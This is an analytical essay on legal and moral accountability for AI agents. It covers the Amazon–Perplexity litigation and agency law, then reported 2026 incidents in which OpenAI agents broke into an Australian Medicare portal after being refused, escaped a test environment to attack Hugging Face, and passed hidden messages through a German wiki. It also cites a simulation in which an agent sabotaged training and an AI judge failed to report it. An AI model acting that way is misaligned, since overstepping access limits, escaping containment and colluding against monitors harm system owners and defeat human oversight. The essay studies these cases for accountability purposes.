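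Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a user's direction automatically has the "same permissions" as the user (*Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing*). It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business from AI agents, which "don't have eyeballs" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

### One account, two authorisers

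The woman has authority over her money and her orders, and Amazon has authority over its servers and the terms on which it sells. Neither can give Perplexity permission on the other's behalf. If an agent needs permission from both, either can block it by refusing.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had taken roughly this view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it kept using that access after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let him in even though the friend gave him permission to open the box.

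Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. On 9 March 2026 the district court found that Amazon was likely to succeed. It held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation, even if users had permitted the Assistant to enter their accounts.

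The court issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided, barring the agent from Amazon's password-protected accounts. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction proved wrong, but the court refused. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

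### "A tool, not a person"

When the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. Stockopedia reports that he said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. If the user was handing over a key, Perplexity would have been in much the same position as Power.

On 4 August the court took a different view, holding that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies but not software, so the court treated the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also reasoned that accessing a computer meant entering the system itself, and Perplexity's servers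 never communicated directly with Amazon's. Power Ventures was different because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without first going through a user's machine.

The court ruled without deciding whether a customer's permission overrides a retailer's refusal. If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it did not need permission under the CFAA. The customer did access them, but she already had Amazon's permission to use her account.

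Perplexity won partly because the court rejected Perplexity's own description of the technology. When Amazon first threatened to sue, Perplexity wrote that software used to be a tool "like a wrench" but was "also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent", in a post quoted by TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*. That description would have made the case harder to win, because a worker who gets every instruction from Perplexity's servers looks at least partly like Perplexity's worker.

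The court gave other reasons for lifting the injunction. It applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who used agents. It also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price.

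The decision covers only how this agent interacted with Amazon.com, on the evidence so far, under the CFAA and a similar California law. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on those claims. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does, and said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

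### Whether more autonomy would change who acted

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* quotes the court's observation that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. This observation supports Perplexity less clearly than the reversal suggests. If buying the batteries takes 12 screenshots, the woman sets the goal with one instruction, and Perplexity's servers then send 12 instructions that determine nearly every step.

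The facts in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's excerpt include the agent's dependence on both parties and the route its messages took. These can vary independently. An agent could act on a single request or restock a household for years on a standing instruction, and in either case its commands could reach Amazon from the user's computer or directly from the company's servers.

| What connects to Amazon | What the user decides | Who probably accesses Amazon under the CFAA |
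|---|---|---|
| Her computer | Each purchase | The user |
| Her computer | Only a standing instruction to restock | Probably the user, but less certain |
| Perplexity's servers | Each purchase | Possibly Perplexity, as in *Power Ventures* |
| Perplexity's servers | Only a standing instruction to restock | Perplexity, more probably than in any other row |

The last column is a prediction based on the court's reasoning, because no court has decided the lower three cases. Cooley notes that the panel left open whether a developer could be liable if its agent had greater autonomy or more direct contact with a website's servers.

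On this reading, Perplexity could change its legal position by moving the browser from the woman's laptop to its own servers, even if her request, the batteries she got and the agent's autonomy all stayed the same. It makes some sense for the browser's location to matter under the CFAA, because the statute is about entering computers and the location determines whose machine made contact. But it is a poor guide to who should answer for a bad purchase, which depends much more on who chose the product.

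Software is not a person, so greater autonomy could not make the Assistant itself legally responsible under the CFAA. It could only make the court more likely to treat the company, instead of the user, as the one who acted. But an agent that needs less direction from its user may not get more from its developer. Suppose the woman asks an agent for the best deal on batteries, and it enters a part of the site reserved for business buyers. She didn't know that section existed, and nobody at the company knew the agent would go there. The CFAA requires intentional access, and it is hard to say which person intended this. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

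Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do to help their users. Courts would then treat a company that crosses some "currently invisible line" as the legally relevant actor. He compares the case with a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. As he understands it, RMG also relayed some of the brokers' requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder to block. Goldman thinks such a test could reconcile the two cases, but would lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive litigation.

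### What the ruling leaves the customer

If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, any breach of its rules may also be hers. The court stated in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its user terms of service. Amazon could close her account or perhaps sue her for breach of contract.

A customer who uses a forbidden agent in her own account is much less likely to be guilty of hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was allowed to use that database. IAPP argues that after *Van Buren* the CFAA doesn't cover conduct that amounts to a breach of contract. The customer seems to be in a similar position to the officer.

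Suppose the Assistant orders the batteries without asking the user to confirm. It decides what she buys without needing approval, and Amazon can hold her accountable, so the order belongs in row 1 of the eight combinations. As in the Tempe crash, the rating doesn't show how little the accountable person had to do with the details. She chose neither the seller nor the product, and may not have known that Amazon objected to the agent.

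### From hacking law to contract law

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

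Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended case. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Calling the Assistant a tool would not defeat that claim, because it concerns what the employees did. On 1 December, the judge was reported to have trimmed the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final decision on any of the claims.

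On 20 September, Amazon also began using technical measures to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told people who sent Muse to shop there that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". It was relying on its agreement with the customer, which the August ruling had left intact.

Amazon did not need a court order to do this. Whatever the CFAA means, Amazon has effective authority over any agent it can detect, but it loses much of that authority when an agent looks like an ordinary customer. Amazon complains that neither Comet's agent nor Muse identifies itself, but an agent that did so would be easy to block, so developers have a reason not to identify their agents.

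Whether Amazon is entitled to refuse these agents is a separate question. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also argues that Muse appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent can use them without seeing them. But Amazon earns money from advertising that a customer's agent may ignore, so it has a financial interest in which agents it judges dangerous. The demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than a complete ban, because it would help Amazon investigate fraud and attacks without overriding a customer's choice of how to shop. However, it would protect that choice only if Amazon also had to give a good reason for refusing an agent that had identified itself.

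### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency has long dealt with people who act for others and sometimes exceed their instructions. The person who gives the instructions is the *principal*, and the person who acts for her is the *agent*. An agent has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has told or shown him. He has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that he may act for her.

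Suppose a woman tells a stationer that her assistant will buy supplies for her, and privately tells the assistant to spend no more than $50. He orders $400 of ink. He had actual authority to spend only $50, but he had apparent authority for the whole order, because she had told the stationer he would be buying for her, the stationer didn't know about the limit, and ink is an ordinary thing for him to buy. She therefore has to pay the $400, and can try to recover the excess from her assistant. If she had never spoken to the stationer, the assistant's own claim to be buying for her would not have created apparent authority.

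Apparent authority is useful because it places the risk on the person who could most easily have prevented the misunderstanding. The woman could have told the stationer about the limit more easily than the stationer could have checked every order with her.

The doctrine applies awkwardly to Comet. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program cannot be a legal agent. If the Assistant spends $400 instead of $15, the woman can't recover the money from it and would have to claim against Perplexity, whose terms may limit what it owes her. Courts can treat a company as an agent, as one did provisionally in *Mobley v. Workday*, but here a court would have to decide that Perplexity, and not just its software, was acting for her.

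Apparent authority also assumes that the seller knows it is dealing with somebody's agent. When the Assistant doesn't identify itself, Amazon believes the woman is placing the order herself. Amazon therefore has a strong argument that she is bound, especially since most American states have adopted a uniform law under which automated programs can form contracts even if nobody reviews the terms. Identification might protect customers as well as the retailer, because Amazon would at least know that an order might exceed the customer's instructions and could ask her to confirm anything unusually expensive.

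### An airline that answered for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information its website chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly.

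Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also said Moffatt did not have to know that one page was more reliable than another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information that a customer reasonably relied on, and awarded CA$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

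The tribunal's result resembles one based on apparent authority, although the tribunal didn't need the law of agency to reach it. Air Canada had not authorised the chatbot to change its refund policy, but it had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. Air Canada could also find out much more easily than Moffatt that the answers were wrong.

The chatbot and the Assistant are both tools, but that does not establish whose. Air Canada chose and deployed the chatbot to speak for the company. The Assistant acts in a customer's account at her request, so it is more natural to treat its access as hers. But Perplexity also presents the Assistant to its own customers as able to shop for them. If the Assistant wrongly tells a customer that an item is returnable, *Moffatt* is probably a better guide to Perplexity's responsibility than the August ruling, which concerned only who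 had entered Amazon's computers. However, *Moffatt* is a small-claims tribunal decision and does not bind other courts in Canada or the United States.

### Giving software limited authority

A human assistant can ignore a $50 spending limit, but a website can be built to refuse any order that exceeds a program's limit. The usual method is a *scoped credential*, a digital pass that permits only certain actions, often for a limited time. The woman might ask Amazon for a pass that lets her agent search the store and spend up to $15 before midnight, instead of letting it use her whole account. Amazon would check the pass before accepting an order from the agent. The agent would not need her password and could not use the pass to change her delivery address.

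Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide a program's authority into four sets: the data it can access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it can use and the actions it may take. They argue that traditional access control governs only the first, so organisations need to check the other three when the program acts. A shopping agent, for example, could be allowed to read the woman's past orders but not to infer from them that she is ill. The checkout page would be a tool, and placing an order would be an action. Amazon can enforce a spending limit fairly easily, but a limit on inference is much harder to enforce because the agent may draw the inference on a computer Amazon can't see.

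Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, so a credential also needs to become narrower, or at least no broader, at each handoff. The Assistant might ask a second agent to compare prices and give it permission to search but not to buy. One kind of credential, known as a *macaroon*, enforces this with a chain of codes. Each code comes from a function H that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Amazon starts with a secret key, K:

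s₀ = H(K, account number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "spend at most $15")

s₂ = H(s₁, "search only")

The woman's browser receives s₀, adds the spending limit and gives the Assistant only s₁. The Assistant adds its own restriction, "search only", and gives the second agent only s₂, along with the list of restrictions. The second agent can add a further restriction by calculating s₃, but it can't remove "search only" because it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. Amazon knows K, so it can recalculate the whole chain and check that nobody has altered it.

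The benefit grows with the number of handoffs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a task passes through eight handoffs, and the agent at each one has a 5% chance of attempting something the woman did not permit. If these chances are independent, about 34% of tasks (1 − 0.95⁸) will include at least one such attempt. If credentials block nine in ten attempts, the chance that one gets through at each handoff falls to 0.5%, and an attempt will succeed in only about 4% of tasks. Real failures may not be independent, because all eight agents could run on the same faulty model. Still, an error rate that seems tolerable for one agent may be too high for a chain of them.

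An agent with valid credentials can still misunderstand its task. Suppose the woman asks for batteries that will fit her smoke alarm. The Assistant asks the next agent for "long-lasting batteries", and by the fourth handoff the request has become "cheap batteries". She receives a $9 pack that doesn't fit, even though every agent stayed within its permissions. A dishonest seller could also use hidden text to steer an agent towards an inferior product that costs less than $15. More detailed permissions would help only if somebody had foreseen the mistake.

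Scoped credentials also don't resolve the dispute between Amazon and its customers. Amazon would have to issue them, so it could refuse any agent it disliked. Perplexity could enforce the woman's limits in its own browser without Amazon's cooperation, but she would then depend on Perplexity to restrain its own software. Credentials from Amazon would protect her better against a faulty agent, but they would also let Amazon block agents she wants to use.

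A record of each handoff can help when the permissions fail. Darapaneni and colleagues propose one entry per handoff, in a trail from the original data to the final action and its effects. For the smoke alarm, each entry would need to include who passed on the task, what they permitted and how they described it. The woman could then see that the Assistant had dropped the words "smoke alarm", and would know to ask Perplexity for her $9.

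## AI agents that entered systems without permission

Perplexity's shopping agent at least had its user's permission to enter her Amazon account, but in June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into an Australian government server without anyone's permission. Some philosophers think machines that choose their own actions can cause harm that no person can fairly be blamed for. The Australian case is a useful test of that view because OpenAI says it never intended the break-in.

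### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions like those a user might ask, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's account. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

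Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal denied it access several times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, but the agent eventually got in. It then ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own.

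The portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, as News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. The information the agent took later became public, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report.

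### What OpenAI and the portal's owner had allowed

OpenAI says its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, published those statistics but did not let outsiders use the server behind them.

| Action | Had OpenAI allowed it? | Had Services Australia allowed it? | Did the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read published statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
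| Read internal files and credentials | No | No | Yes |
| Run commands and write files on the server | No | No | Yes |
| Read individual medical records | No | No | OpenAI found no evidence that it did |

Only the government could authorise access to its server, so OpenAI's permission could not have been enough, even though the two columns of permissions match. If an OpenAI manager had told the agent to copy the internal files, the access would still have been unauthorised.

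In Robodebt, officials exceeded their powers, but here the agent exceeded the limits set by its developer and by the system's owner. Process autonomy alone would not have led to this, because a program that requests the same page every night with nobody watching would have stopped when it was refused. The agent needed self-direction to look for another way in.

OpenAI's limit was also only an expectation about how the model would behave. It could restrain the agent only if training had made the agent follow it or a technical barrier had enforced it. Scoped credentials would not have helped either, because they limit only agents that use them to gain access.

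OpenAI's agents also reached systems at three other agencies, where it is less clear what the owners had allowed. For example, they retrieved survey statistics and configuration data from the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's access policies. If the policies let outsiders read the statistics, downloading them was ordinary research. A server may return information its owner never agreed to share, so an agent cannot infer permission from a successful download.

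### Eighty-three days without notice

OpenAI discovered the Medicare access only because a larger incident in July led it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the access by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

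The email was also wrong about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the company's later statement listed them among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia might reasonably have changed fewer passwords because of the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September. He said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

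OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical counterparts instead of ministers. He said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident.

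KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had also begun monitoring its training runs in real time. The week before the hearing, this allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The warning came much faster than in June, but the new precautions evidently did not keep the agent out.

### What the government did next

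On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the review's findings. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create an AI safety regulator that can penalise companies.

One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company developed a model that engages in harmful conduct and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the conduct, which would avoid the difficulty American courts face with hacking laws that require intentional access. They would still have to establish which steps were reasonable, and might have trouble proving harm in a case like this one, whose direct effects Albanese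 called minor.

It is unclear whether the June access was a crime under existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, while Arab 48 describes the question as unclear. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police did not investigate because they had received no formal report of a crime. The absence of charges is therefore weak evidence that no offence occurred.

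### The attack on Hugging Face

The larger incident took place at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

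METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI also found that the agents had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

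Several bodies then sought answers:

- **The companies.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.
- **Outside investigators.** METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their reports the same day as OpenAI.
- **The Senate.** Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.
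- **The Federal Trade Commission.** An official confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. These pauses probably cost the company a lot, but it chose them and could decide when they ended, so they are weaker evidence of accountability than if a regulator had imposed them.

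How soon OpenAI had to explain itself seems to have depended heavily on whether the victim could detect its agents. Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself, so the public learned of the attack within days. The Medicare portal's owner didn't notice them and had to wait for OpenAI to report the intrusion. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in another case, agents used a German wiki as a message board and OpenAI did not disclose it for weeks.

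### The argument that nobody is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. To have that control, she must know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can usually meet this condition, but a machine that learns changes its own behaviour in ways that neither can predict. Matthias concludes that neither is responsible for what it then does. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

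Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not choose the target, and may have warned the army that the weapon could make such choices. The officer who sent it could not control its decision. The weapon itself cannot be held responsible either, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

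OpenAI can fairly be blamed for the break-in if it knew that an agent might do something like this, even if it could not predict the details. It probably had no way to know that an agent would enter this portal on this particular morning, and Matthias's argument would excuse it if blame required such knowledge. But a farmer who leaves a gate open can fairly be blamed if a cow wanders onto the road and causes an accident, because she knew that some cow might, even though she did not know which one.

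OpenAI had some reason to expect forbidden shortcuts of this kind. DeBardeleben cites a US government institute's December 2025 collection of examples of agents cheating in evaluations. Cheating on a test is much milder than breaking into a server, so the examples alone do not prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the Medicare incident. The scale of its testing strengthens the case. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and a company running agents on that scale has to plan for rare behaviour. If only one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten on average, and the chance of having none would be about 0.005%.

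OpenAI knew much more by the time of the New South Wales hack than it did in June, because its own review had already found the earlier break-ins. Matthias's responsibility gap can therefore close with experience, even if nobody learns to predict individual actions.

Sparrow's argument has less force here because the people who trained the model and the people who ran it worked for the same company. An army and a weapons manufacturer might each blame the other, but Australia could address OpenAI whichever group was at fault. Deciding whom to address would have been harder if OpenAI had sold the agent to a university, which then gave it the question about skin medicines. OpenAI could have blamed the university's choice of task and permissions, and the university could have blamed the model's training.

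It may still be hard to decide which OpenAI employee deserves blame. Someone approved a run without the full safeguards, someone designed the monitoring, and someone decided how quickly to notify the victims. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, which could arise just as easily with a badly maintained bridge. An investigator with access to the company's records could resolve much of it.

### Four gaps instead of one

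In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that "responsibility gap" covers several different problems. The Medicare case looks different depending on which of these problems is considered.

| Gap | What is missing | The Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | Doubtful for any particular employee, but OpenAI chose the safeguards and the monitoring |
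| Moral accountability | People who can explain to others what they did with the system and why | OpenAI reconstructed the access, but its first account was wrong about the credentials |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain themselves to citizens | The government answered questions but kept the review's findings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | OpenAI had no settled standard for notifying victims and detected the access almost two months late |

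The last gap is the clearest of the four, and a company can close it without predicting what its models will do, by giving a named employee the job of watching for unauthorised access and the power to stop a run. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary actions, which suggests that its staff did not know exactly what they owed the victims.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to include new kinds of technology. For example, people can demand reasons from a developer and respond to a system's conduct by correcting it. Demanding reasons fits the Medicare case well, since Australians easily found someone to question. Correcting the system is a less convincing answer, because OpenAI can retrain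 the model without giving Services Australia an explanation or redress.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs asks those who believe responsibility gaps exist to specify when they occur and explain why they would be so bad. He thinks the main worries, about harmful consequences and the ethics of war, are weaker than they look. His second question applies to the break-in. Even if it was unfair to blame anyone for it, a law could still make OpenAI pay Services Australia for the investigation and repairs, just as British law makes an insurer pay for a crash it had no part in causing. Some victims might feel that payment without blame is inadequate, but that is a narrower problem than having nobody to seek redress from.

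### A clear party and weak consequences

OpenAI was the responsible party in the Medicare case. It trained the model, chose its safeguards, ran it and apologised for what it did. But Australia lacked a reliable way to find out about the break-in and impose consequences for it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could decide whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The inquiry could question Kwon, but it could not fine OpenAI.

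In June the case belonged in row 2 of the eight combinations. The agent decided what happened on the server, it ran without approval, and no forum knew enough to ask about it. The October hearing provided a forum and some explanation, but no penalty. The agent had only effective authority throughout, because nobody had given it formal authority.

Mandatory reporting would address the weakest point, but the size of the penalties matters. Suppose a break-in would cost a company A$20 million in fines and lost business once it became public, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it. Reporting costs A$20 million, while silence costs only A$2 million on average. With an extra penalty F for concealment, reporting becomes cheaper when:

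0.1 × (20 + F) > 20

F therefore has to exceed A$180 million. If the law reduces the cost of a prompt report to A$5 million, F only has to exceed A$30 million. This is a good reason to protect companies that come forward, and the review also recommended exploring such protection. But full protection would remove much of the incentive to prevent break-ins.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, says "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" when companies are this wealthy, and wants the people in charge of them to be criminally liable. Personal liability would be harder to treat as a business cost. But prosecutors would have to connect a particular manager to the failure, so it depends more than a corporate fine does on solving the problem of many hands.

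### An agent with no career to lose

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, thinks holding the company accountable is only a partial answer. When an organisation gives an employee access to its systems, it relies partly on her knowing that she could lose her job or her freedom for misconduct. An AI agent can lose neither. People can retrain it or shut it down, but he considers this engineering rather than accountability because the agent has no personal stake in the outcome. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, a mismatch he calls *accountability asymmetry*.

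He also objects to saying that the agents at Hugging Face went "rogue". On the available evidence, they kept pursuing the objective OpenAI had set after the barriers around them failed. The same seems true of the Medicare agent, which was still looking for a spending figure when it entered the server.

The asymmetry is clearest when an employee is given the same question. Suppose she thinks finding the figure is worth A$100 to her, and that breaking into the portal carries a 5% chance of a punishment as bad as losing A$50,000. The expected cost of breaking in is A$2,500, so she reports that she could not find the figure.

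DeBardeleben is right that an agent does not weigh its own future in this way, but training can imitate part of the effect. Suppose a developer rewards a correct answer with 1 point, and an agent's chance of finding it is 20% by permitted means and 90% by breaking in. The developer subtracts 5 points whenever it catches a break-in. Breaking in then earns more on average unless the developer catches at least 14% of attempts:

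0.7 / 5 = 0.14

Training would probably discourage break-ins if the developer caught half of them, and encourage them if it caught one in a hundred. A law can deter an employee who has only read about it, even if she has never been caught breaking one. Models penalised for some shortcuts may also learn to avoid others, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Still, the practical difference between employees and agents seems to depend heavily on detection, and OpenAI took almost two months to detect the Medicare access.

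DeBardeleben accepts that training can improve behaviour and that the threat of punishment often fails to restrain people. He offers no measurements comparing the two, and an agent with no career to lose might still break into fewer systems than an ambitious employee. His paper therefore supports the claim that agents lack a particular kind of restraint better than it supports any claim about how often they misbehave.

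He is wary of giving agents something to lose, because an agent that valued its own survival might respond to penalties by hiding its mistakes or resisting shutdown. He prefers to separate the agent that proposes an action from whoever approves it, limit what each can access, and have someone else review the records. OpenAI could, for instance, require separate approval before an agent writes anything to an outside server.

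These checks have to fail in different ways to be of much use. Two monitors that each miss 10% of break-ins will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it objected to, and an AI judge did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Two copies of one model would therefore be a poor choice for agent and judge.

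He discusses the most obvious objection, that we already hold the makers of machines such as autopilots responsible without expecting the machines to fear punishment. He replies that liability comes after the harm, whereas something has to stop the agent beforehand. But a company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to install a barrier before it starts the run, so liability can influence the system's designers before any harm occurs. In June 2026, however, OpenAI had much less to fear than an employee who broke into the same portal might have had. The Australian government had not noticed anything, and OpenAI could decide for itself whether to tell it.
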